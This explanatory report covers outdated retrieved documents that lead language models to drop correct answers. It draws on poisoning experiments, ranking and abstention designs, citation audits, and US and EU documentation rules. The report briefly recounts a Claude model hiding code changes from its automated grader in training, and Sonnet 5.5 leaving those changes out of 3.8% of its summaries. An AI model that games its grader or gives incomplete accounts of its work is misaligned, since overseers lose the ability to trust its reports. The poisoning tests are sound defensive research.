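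In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested whether an outdated document can make a model give up a correct answer. They collected 317 reversals from dated official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, ending four decades in which courts had deferred to federal agencies.

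Researchers first asked a model each question without any document and kept only the questions it answered correctly. They then asked again with a line giving the old recommendation and its year. If the model now failed to give the current answer, they counted it as "poisoned", even though the old recommendation was genuine. A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 185 of 200.

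The prompts for the medical questions introduced the document in different ways. One version used a plain heading with the year, and another described the document as the "most current". Some prompts also included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge.

| Heading | Told to follow the document? | Llama-3.1-8B poisoned | Qwen2.5-7B poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
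| Plain, with year | No | 30% | 37% |
| "Most current" | No | 34% | 61% |
| Plain, with year | Yes | 66% | 75% |
| "Most current" | Yes | 66% | 76% |

The instruction to follow the document roughly doubled the rate, and the heading made no clear difference when that instruction was present. But without the instruction, the words "most current" raised Qwen's rate from 37% to 61%. Software that puts such a label on everything it retrieves could therefore do harm even without the instruction.

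A model that adopts old advice after being told to follow the document is following its instructions. The 30% and 37% are therefore better evidence of a weakness in the models, while the higher rates show a risk in systems that use such an instruction. A hospital has a good reason to use one, because without it the checker might rely on the seven-day course it learned in training. The instruction that makes a model accept an outdated rule also makes it accept a correction. With the same instruction and a current document, six models corrected between 97% and 100% of the medical answers they had got wrong on their own, and no right answer became wrong.

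Ahmed and colleagues then tested four models in all four fields, again with the instruction to follow the document.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

The larger models were no safer overall, and they did worse in medicine. Each figure is based on 37 to 75 questions, so small differences mean little, but every model had its highest rate in medicine.

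Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions in every field correctly. When given one outdated document, it changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers (89%) and 12 of its 46 correct law answers. The paper does not state which instruction GPT-5.5 received, but it reports the medical result alongside those for models told to follow the document, so GPT-5.5 more likely received that instruction too. If so, the 89% should be compared with Llama-3.1-70B's 91%, not with the 30% and 37% for models without the instruction.

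The researchers supplied every document themselves, so these figures don't measure how often a real search returns an outdated one. Each document was also a single line that stated the old advice flatly, with no newer text beside it, whereas a real search would often return both old and new advice.

Epstein's results with live searches are more encouraging. In July 2026 he let ten models search the web, and all of them improved, scoring between 84% and 95%. He had written some of the questions so that the easiest answer to find online was out of date or came from another country. He expected searching to lower scores on these, but the models improved on them too. He ran this test only once, on an early version of the questions. Australian rules are also on official websites that a search engine can find, while a hospital's internal protocols may not be. The search tools in TempoMed-Bench,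 the test of changed medical guidelines, gave mixed results.

### When retrieval does more harm than good

Whether retrieval helps on balance depends on how often the search returns an old document and on how much the model already knows. Take only questions about rules that have changed. Let *k* be the share the model gets right on its own, *q* the share of searches that return an outdated document, and *f* the share of right answers that such a document overturns. Suppose also that a current document always produces the right answer, and that an outdated one never corrects a wrong answer. Retrieval then corrects a share (1 − *k*)(1 − *q*) of all answers and spoils a share *kqf*, so

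change in accuracy = (1 − *k*)(1 − *q*) − *kqf*

The change is zero when *q* = (1 − *k*) / (1 − *k* + *kf*). If searches return outdated documents more often than that, the hospital would get better answers without retrieval.

In the invented audit, the antibiotic checker got 20% of orders under changed rules right. With *f* = 0.89, GPT-5.5's rate in medicine, retrieval would improve its accuracy unless more than 82% of searches returned an outdated guideline. For a model that already got 95% right, retrieval would lower accuracy if more than 5.6% of searches returned an outdated guideline. With *f* = 0.30, the 5.6% threshold would rise to about 15%.

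A hospital that replaces an old model with a much newer one may therefore need fewer outdated documents in its library than before, even though the new model is better. The newer model's advantage is temporary because *k* falls as more rules change after its cutoff. The hospital can estimate *k* and *f* by running its test orders with no document, with the current one and with the old one, and can estimate *q* from its search logs.

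### What a date tells a model

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether it helps to show the model how old a document is. They chose 50 cases in which advice was reversed and official sources establish when the old advice stopped applying. They gave each model the same old document and the same two possible answers twice, once with the question dated before the change, when the old answer was right, and once with it dated after.

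When the prompt gave only the dates, Qwen2.5-72B switched from the old answer to the new one in 6 of the 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. When the prompt also stated when the old advice stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50. Llama switched in 47 when the end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. The two small models improved much less. For them, the old answer was at most 42 percentage points more common before the change than after it.

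Models do poorly with dates alone partly because the dates don't provide enough information. A guideline from 2015 may or may not still be in force in 2026. If the prompt also includes the date the guideline ceased to apply, the model only has to compare two dates, which large models do well. But a document usually can't contain the date of its own future repeal, so keeping a retrieval system current requires somebody to add that date when the replacement appears.

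Asking the model whether a document is outdated is a weak safeguard. When Ahmed and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B the medical recommendations one at a time, it labelled all 87 outdated ones as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen2.5-7B gave uncertain verdicts on 76 of the outdated ones and labelled only one as superseded. Even when Llama had labelled a recommendation as superseded, it often failed to give the current answer if a separate prompt told it to follow the document. This happened for 35 of 53 such outdated recommendations.

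### Putting newer documents first

A retrieval system can also use dates before the model sees anything. Ahmed and colleagues built libraries with one current and two outdated documents for each question and ranked the results by

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × supersession

Similarity measures how closely the document matches the question. Recency is 0 for the oldest year in the library and 1 for the newest. Supersession is 1 if the text contains explicit wording about replacing other guidance, and 0 otherwise.

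Suppose a hospital's library holds a 2020 pneumonia guideline and its 2025 replacement, and neither mentions the other. Their similarities to the query are 0.80 and 0.75. When the software combines similarity with date, the old guideline scores 0.40 and the new one 0.875, so the new one ranks first. But if somebody saved the old file again in 2026 and the software uses that date, the old guideline scores 0.90 and the new one 0.375, so the old one ranks first.

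| Field and model | Poisoned, ranked by similarity | Poisoned, ranked with correct dates |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% | 54.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 61.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% | 56.3% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% | 52.9% |

Ranking by recency lowered the rate of poisoned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, but more than half of the answers were still poisoned. Chance could explain only the smallest of the four reductions. The benefit depends heavily on the set-up. In an earlier, simpler test, where the current document had a correct date, a recency rule reduced GPT-4o's poisoned answers from 16 of 66 to none. Without dates, the new ranking made little difference. With wrong dates, it never chose the current document, which is worse than ignoring dates.

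Selecting documents by recency can also give the wrong result, because a new leaflet may repeat outdated advice and a ten-year-old guideline may still be the official one. Recording the dates when each recommendation takes effect and expires addresses both cases.

### Taking old texts out of the library

If the hospital knows when a guideline stopped applying, the software can exclude every passage that wasn't valid on the date of the order, so the model doesn't have to decide which guideline applies. Reviews of past treatment still need the old text, so the hospital should move it to an archive and search the archive only for questions about the past. Keeping current and archived text in separate indexes would be safer than filtering a single index, since a filter can fail without anyone noticing.

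Old documents can also mislead the people who maintain the library. Epstein based one answer key on a 2017 review, which recommended preventive treatment for ten years or until age 21 for an Aboriginal teenager who has had acute rheumatic fever without heart disease. The Australian guideline had reduced the ten years to five in 2020. As a result, 19 of the 28 models were marked wrong for giving the current answer and 8 were marked right for giving the old one, until Epstein corrected the key in October 2026.

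His project already had a program that fetched each source again and confirmed that the quoted sentence was still there. That check finds edited pages, but it misses pages left unchanged after another document replaced them. To find those, the hospital's librarian would have to compare the library with the lists of current editions from the organisations that issue the guidelines.

Replacing a document also changes the system that the pharmacists tested, even though the weights stay the same. They know which text changed, so they can limit the retesting to orders that the new guideline affects and some orders for other infections, in case the search now wrongly returns the new passage for those.

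### Legal and clinical tools in use

Companies that sell legal research tools promoted retrieval early on as a way to prevent invented citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford University study, found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters still gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. GPT-4 did worse without such a tool, so retrieval reduced errors but did not eliminate them. The study is too old to show how reliable today's products are.

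In medicine, two studies from June 2026 reached opposite conclusions about retrieval-based tools. A team at NYU Langone compared three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, with two commercial tools for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models did better on all three tests, according to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026). On questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

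The journal's reviewers objected that the general models might have learned the published test questions in training. The team then added 100 real questions from doctors and had twelve doctors rate the answers without knowing which system had written them. The general models again scored higher. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and accused the team of hiding a conflict of interest, because the team had earlier asked for access to the company's system. The team's leader, Eric Oermann, replied that the team had disclosed the relevant interests and stood by the study.

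Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the reverse. They had 149 doctors compare pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. For accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins was 25 percentage points higher than its share of losses, GPT-5.5's was 21 points lower, and the other two won about as often as they lost. But OpenEvidence ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors it contacted completed it.

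The choice of questions may explain part of the disagreement. The NYU team used 100 questions that doctors had asked a general chatbot, and Feng and colleagues took most of theirs from OpenEvidence, so each kind of system did best on questions from its own users. This can't explain all of it, because OpenEvidence also did best, by a smaller margin, on a public set of questions that Feng and colleagues included.

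Neither study can show whether retrieval helps. Feng and colleagues let the general models search the web, so every system they compared could retrieve documents. OpenEvidence and UpToDate don't disclose how their tools work, and CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* points out that the NYU team therefore couldn't tell why those tools did worse. Neither study reports how often each product relies on a superseded guideline, which a hospital choosing between them would also want to know.

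### Checking what a citation supports

A pharmacist can check that a cited guideline exists, that it was in force on the day of the order, and that it contains the recommendation. If all three are true, the advice agrees with the guideline, however the model produced it. But the checker may have produced "five days" from its weights and added the citation afterwards. That makes no difference to today's patient, but when the guideline changes again and the librarian replaces the document, a checker that isn't using it will keep recommending five days.

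To check whether the retrieved passage determines the answer, an auditor can run the same order without the passage, and again with a test copy in which the course lasts six days. If the answer stays at five days each time, the passage isn't determining it. Ahmed and colleagues similarly compared answers with and without a document. They also used white-box access to trace the influence of one piece of information. In the two large models, they copied the internal numbers at the date of the question from a prompt in which the old advice was still valid into one in which it had expired. The models' preference moved strongly back towards the old answer. Copying the numbers around the document's own date had almost no effect. They ran this copying test on only 20 questions per model, each with two fixed answers, so it is far from a routine audit of free text.

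Doctors' ratings are a poor substitute for checking citations. In Feng and colleagues' study, doctors took a median of 127 seconds to compare two answers on five scales, which is barely enough time to open the sources. In the main analysis, they saw the text of the answers but not the list of citations, and rated the quality of the sources from that. Their agreement on which answer was easier to verify was only slightly better than chance.

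A language model could check every citation, but its reliability depends on what it has to judge. When Feng and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to compare the answers the doctors had compared, it strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings of the four systems tended to be the opposite of the doctors'. Ahmed and colleagues' automatic grader had the easier task of deciding whether an answer matched the old recommendation, the new one or neither, and it agreed with people in 92.5% of cases. A hospital would probably do better to ask the model whether a passage recommends five days than whether it is a good source, and to have pharmacists check a sample of the results.

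### When the system should not answer

When the library has no valid passage for an order, or has two that disagree, the safest response is to abstain and pass the order to a pharmacist. Epstein's results show how much abstaining can change the number of wrong answers, even without retrieval.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 54.7% | 24.8% | 20.4% |
| Mistral Small | 53.3% | 46.7% | 0% |

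The two models got roughly the same number of rules right, but Haiku gave about half as many wrong answers. It also refused a fifth of the questions, which a person would have had to handle. Epstein ran Haiku through a different service from most of the other models, without a record of all its settings, so some of its refusals may be due to the service. Nobody checked whether each refusal was sensible.

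Models are less good at recognising when a guideline leaves a question open. Epstein included five vaccination questions on which the Australian guideline gives no instruction, and 82% of the answers gave one anyway. So the hospital shouldn't rely on the model alone to decide when to abstain. Ordinary software can apply part of the rule before the model runs by sending an order to a pharmacist whenever no retrieved passage was valid on that date.

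Abbas and colleagues recommend also keeping this option open after the model has answered, in case a check finds conflicting evidence. For clinical assistants that work offline, they advise abstaining readily and showing doctors how fresh the evidence is. They offer this as a design principle, not a measured result. The right threshold will depend on the pharmacy's staff, because if the checker passes on more orders than the pharmacists can read carefully, they may start approving them without looking.

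## What must be documented, and what do regulators require?

If the hospital's pharmacists started approving orders without reading them, their managers would notice only if the software recorded how long each review took and how often the pharmacists overruled the checker. The hospital can keep these records, but it depends on the developer for documents about the model's training and known weaknesses. American and European rules cover parts of both kinds of documentation, though few deal directly with outdated knowledge.

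### What developers publish about a model

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a short document giving a model's intended uses and its test results for different groups of people. In the same year, *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues) proposed datasheets that record how and why a dataset was collected. Developers of large language models now publish longer system cards, which also cover safety tests and the safeguards around the model.

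Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) summarizes the company's system cards for general readers. The table compares the hub's entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, with what the hospital would need to know before using that model to check antibiotic orders.

| What the hospital needs | What the entry contains |
|---|---|
| The cutoff for each subject | No cutoff date; Anthropic gives dates for whole models on other pages |
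| The sources of the training data | Broad categories, such as public internet text, private datasets and data generated by other models |
| The exact version | The model's name and month of release |
| Known failures | Results on invented facts, misleading behaviour, political bias and dangerous uses |

The results on invented facts are the most relevant to a hospital. Anthropic asked Sonnet 5.5 factual questions on 41 subjects without letting it look anything up. It got more right than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, but also slightly more wrong, so it must have declined to answer less often. The hospital would want to know how many of the wrong answers were once correct and how many concerned medicine, but the entry combines all the subjects and sorts answers only into right, wrong and declined.

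Other developers are vague about their data too. *Foundation models* are large models, such as those behind chatbots, that other companies build products on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores their developers on how much they disclose. It found that they were least open about their training data and the computing power used for training. Stanford University (2025) reports that the 13 companies averaged 40 points out of 100. The top group, led by IBM, scored around 75, the middle group around 35, and the bottom group around 15.

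The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the researchers changed the criteria and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The new companies can't account for the whole fall, because Meta's score also dropped, from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The new criteria may account for part of Meta's drop.

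In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell to businesses averaged around five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing how they build their models. This may be because business customers demand more documents, but four companies are too few to establish the reason. A high score means only that a company discloses a lot. A company could describe its data in full and still have trained its model mostly on old guidelines.

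The hospital can measure the model's cutoff in its own subject by testing the model on dated guidelines. But to find out where the training data came from, it needs the developer's records or an audit at an assurance level that gives outsiders access to those records.

### A record of one decision

Suppose that in October, a month after the pneumonia guideline changed, a doctor orders five days of antibiotics. The checker warns that the course is too short, and a pharmacist extends it to seven days. The patient develops severe diarrhoea, a known side effect of antibiotics, and files a complaint the following June. To find out what went wrong, the hospital would need a record like the invented example below.

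| Part of the record | Entry | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The full name of the version that ran | Whether the hospital had approved it |
| Prompt | The order, the patient's details and the instructions | What the model knew about the patient |
| Retrieved documents | The seven-day guideline, in force until September | Whether the guidance applied on that date |
| Threshold | Warn if the score is 0.60 or higher | Whether somebody had changed the setting |
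| Output | Score 0.82, "course too short" | What the pharmacist saw |
| Human action | Changed five days to seven after nine seconds | Whether anyone reviewed the warning properly |

The entries suggest that the fault was in the hospital's library, because the software gave the model an expired guideline. If the record had shown the five-day guideline and the same warning, the fault would have been in the model or its instructions, and cleaning up the library wouldn't have helped. The nine seconds suggest a separate problem in the pharmacy. Without the dates of the retrieved documents and the time of the review, the hospital would know only that the checker had given bad advice.

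Ordinary software should write this record, because a model's own account of its work may be incomplete. Anthropic asked Sonnet 5.5 to summarise records of training sessions in which Claude had concealed code changes from the automated system that graded it. Sonnet 5.5 left out the concealed changes 3.8% of the time.

Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, sets out a simpler record for a small model that sorts cases into three groups. YES means that there is enough evidence to act, NO that there is enough to refuse, and TBD that a person or another system should look at the case. The model gives each label a probability, and separate software then applies this rule:

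decision = the most probable label, if at least one label reaches its threshold; otherwise TBD

For each decision, the software stores identifiers for the input and the model version, the probabilities, the threshold and the final label. One test case shows why the threshold should be recorded. The model had to decide whether "well maybe something will open up for you" supports the claim that a company may have an opening. The correct label was TBD, but the model gave YES a probability of 0.564. With a threshold of 0.50 for every label, the software would have acted on the wrong label, while with 0.60 it would have passed the case to a person. Changing the threshold doesn't change the model's weights, so a reviewer who knew only the model version couldn't tell why one case reached a person and a similar one didn't.

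Chandrasekaran calls a system traceable if a reviewer can identify the model version, test data and thresholds behind a result, and replayable if they can rerun the evaluation from the saved material. Neither property guarantees that a decision is correct. The model mislabelled 7,758 of 44,597 test cases, including about a fifth of the cases it should have labelled TBD. Repeated scoring runs on a second set of cases gave identical results, so a reviewer should be able to reproduce such mistakes exactly. Chandrasekaran works for the company behind the model, and most of the test cases are pairs of sentences from public datasets, not loan applications or medical orders. The error rates are therefore weak evidence of how the model would perform in a bank or a hospital, but either could use the same kind of record.

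How much a replay can check depends on what the hospital saved. With only the probabilities and thresholds, a reviewer can confirm that the software applied its rule correctly, but not that the model produced those probabilities. To confirm that, she needs the same weights and the complete input. If the developer has retired the snapshot, or the model answers differently the second time, the saved output is the best evidence of what the pharmacist saw.

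A replay doesn't explain the output either. If the checker again warns that five days is too short, the first warning probably wasn't a fluke, but the hospital still doesn't know whether the old guideline caused it. An investigator can test this by rerunning the saved prompt with the new guideline in place of the old one and everything else the same. The saved prompts contain medical details, so the hospital has to restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them.

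### What American bank regulators expect

Three federal agencies supervise most American banks: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). On 17 April 2026 they replaced their 2011 guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. The new text is in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2, and the OCC announced it in Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

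The agencies care mostly about performance. They describe testing a model before its first use, including on data from a different period, and then comparing its predictions with outcomes, such as a lender's predicted defaults with its actual ones. Where a model's theory is hard to assess, the agencies suggest that interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical. A bank could therefore follow the guidance while using a model that nobody can explain, if it had good evidence that the model worked.

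The guidance also covers predictive models that go out of date. Banks should watch for changes in their clients, in market conditions and in the relevance of their data, and may need to adjust or rebuild a model that no longer performs as expected. But the agencies don't set a timetable. The 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two versions.

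The guidance excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes simple rule-based software. For example, a bank can process a loan application using a fixed rule that rejects incomplete forms, a statistical score that estimates the risk of default, and a language model that summarises the applicant's bank statements. The guidance covers only the score, although the agencies expect banks to use their general risk management for the rest.

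Even where the guidance applies, it deals mainly with risk to the bank rather than to the applicant. The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and their examples include losses to a bank and errors in its accounts. A bank that refuses reliable borrowers because of inaccurate scores loses some business, but the borrowers may suffer far more harm.

The guidance is not enforceable. The agencies write that they won't criticise a bank for failing to comply with it, though FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) specifies that non-compliance "alone" won't lead to criticism. The agencies can still act if poor management of a model breaks the law or makes a bank's practices unsafe. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

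A bank that buys a model may never see its code or training data. The agencies still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand in general how the model works and to keep checking its results. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that the new text, unlike the old, doesn't explicitly require a contingency plan in case something happens to the supplier. The omission matters more if banks buy models that the developer may retire after little more than a year.

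In April the agencies also promised to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including the kinds they had excluded. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) took this as a sign that formal guidance would follow, and quoted an OCC report that lists lack of explainability and difficulty of validation among the challenges of advanced AI. A Reuters story from June, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, still described the request as planned. OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists no such request through 13 November. The FDIC did publish a request about its technology examinations, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, but it covers subjects such as ransomware and software repairs.

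### What examiners ask about language models

The June story reports that bank examiners, without waiting for new guidance, were already asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending. By October, they were asking whether banks could track and audit the decisions of AI agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Both accounts rely on anonymous sources.

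On 4 November the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, which guides its examiners on AI, particularly the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that the bulletin creates no new requirements and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

OCC examiners can sort each use of AI into one of four risk levels. They consider seven factors, including how serious and reversible a decision is, how independently the system acts and how explainable it is. An unexplainable model may therefore attract closer scrutiny, but the OCC doesn't forbid banks from using it. Technical sophistication alone doesn't determine the risk level. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents, according to an example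 from the OCC's bulletin cited in National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*.

The OCC recognises that a single round of tests may not be enough if updates, new prompts or a supplier's changes can alter how a system behaves after a bank has approved it. This doesn't clearly address the danger that lending rules change while the model stays the same. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* also mentions records detailed enough to reconstruct significant AI actions. For a language model that summarises bank statements, such records would have to include the statements and the prompt, much like the record in the hospital example.

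### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, require American lenders to explain why they refuse a credit application. The lender must give the specific principal reasons, either straight away or when the applicant asks. Saying that the applicant's score was too low or that they didn't meet the lender's internal standards isn't enough. The duty applies whatever technology the lender uses, including language models that SR 26-2 doesn't cover.

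Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives for denying credit must be factors it actually considered, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. If the lender uses a scoring system, it can choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for either applicants who only just passed or all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons for the same applicant.

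| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 points | 55 points | 50 points |
| Time in current job | 10 points | 20 points | 25 points |

The first method makes payment history the main reason, because the applicant is 15 points short there and only 10 short for her time in the job. The second method reverses the shortfalls, so her time in the job comes first. If a score has dozens of factors, the choice of method could determine which four reasons the applicant sees. So even when anyone can read the scorecard, there may be more than one defensible explanation of the result.

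An opaque model doesn't produce a list of points, so the lender has to estimate each factor's influence with a method such as SHAP. If the estimate is plausible but not faithful to the model, the lender breaks the rule, probably without anyone noticing.

According to the same commentary, a lender also need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It can write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. If a notice named Aisha's debts relative to her income, she might suspect a mistake, because her bank relied on an outdated record of her finances. But if Kyle Behm were applying for a loan, a reason this brief would not tell him what change would have led to a different decision.

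The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, has interpreted the duty strictly. In a 2022 circular, it said that lenders can't use a complex algorithm that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In Circular 2023-03, it added that they can't simply pick the closest reason from a sample form. For example, a lender that cuts someone's credit because of where she shops would generally have to say more than "purchasing history". RiskTemplate (2026), a vendor's blog, described the second circular as still applying in April 2026, but this is only weak evidence of the bureau's current position. The duty itself comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on either circular.

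Regulation B has a rule about outdated models, but it applies only to lenders that use applicants' ages in a credit score. These lenders need a statistically sound scoring system and may not count old age against anyone. The system must be based on people who applied within "a reasonable preceding period of time", and the lender must periodically revalidate it and adjust it to keep its predictions accurate. Regulation B sets no maximum age for the data, so lenders and supervisors have to judge what is reasonable.

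### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires more evidence than the American bank guidance, and its duties are binding. Its high-risk category includes AI used to decide who can get a loan or public benefits, and AI in many medical devices. Articles 11 to 15 set out the main duties of the provider, the organisation that develops such a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system.

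These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices.

| Article | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| 11 | Write technical documentation before selling the system, and keep it up to date |
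| 12 | Make the system log events automatically |
| 13 | Give deployers instructions that cover accuracy, limits, maintenance and how to interpret outputs |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it, overrule it and stop it |
| 15 | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and keep performance consistent throughout the system's life |

The technical documentation under Article 11 resembles a model card combined with a datasheet. It includes the system's version and general logic, the origin of its training data, and dated and signed test reports. Regulators can ask to see it, but the provider doesn't have to publish it, so an affected patient may never see it.

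Most of the required documentation is evidence about how the system performs. Providers must help deployers interpret outputs and must describe any technical means of explaining them, but Articles 11 to 15 don't require a model whose every step a person can follow. Article 86 separately gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases certain seriously harmful decisions on a listed high-risk system. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An American lender must name the factors behind a refusal but doesn't have to explain a model's role in it.

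Article 12 leaves open most of what the logs must contain. It doesn't specifically require logging prompts, or retrieved documents with their dates, so a provider might log that the checker issued a warning without saving the guideline behind it. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. If the hospital deleted its logs after six months, the record of the October order would be gone by the time the patient complained in June.

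The Act doesn't explicitly mention outdated knowledge, but two of its articles are relevant. Under Article 13, the instructions must give the system's expected lifetime and the maintenance it needs, including software updates. The antibiotic checker's instructions could state how soon the provider will add a new guideline. Article 15 requires consistent performance, which might also apply to an unchanged checker that becomes less accurate because the guidelines have changed. If an unchanged system were consistent by definition, the article would be useless against this kind of error. Courts haven't ruled on which reading is correct because the duty isn't in force.

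Under the Act, a provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system must have it assessed again. If the system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. This exemption is similar in purpose to the FDA's change control plans, and it fits systems built on another company's language model just as badly.

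A hospital can also become a provider without meaning to. If it gives a general-purpose chatbot a high-risk purpose, the Act can treat the hospital as the provider, with all the duties in the table. The hospital would then have to document a model it didn't train.

### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on a model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

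The information for other companies includes the model's release date, its design, the formats it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data. It doesn't have to include the model's reasons for particular outputs or a training cutoff for each subject. A hospital that had to document its checker would still have to ask the developer for the relevant cutoff or measure it itself.

Every developer, including those that release open models, must also publish a summary of the training data. In the European Commission's template for this summary, developers give the latest date on which they collected data. This is the closest the AI Act's rules come to requiring them to disclose a training cutoff. The date reflects only the newest data, so a developer that added a few web pages in June could truthfully give June, even if the model's knowledge of pneumonia treatment ended two years earlier.
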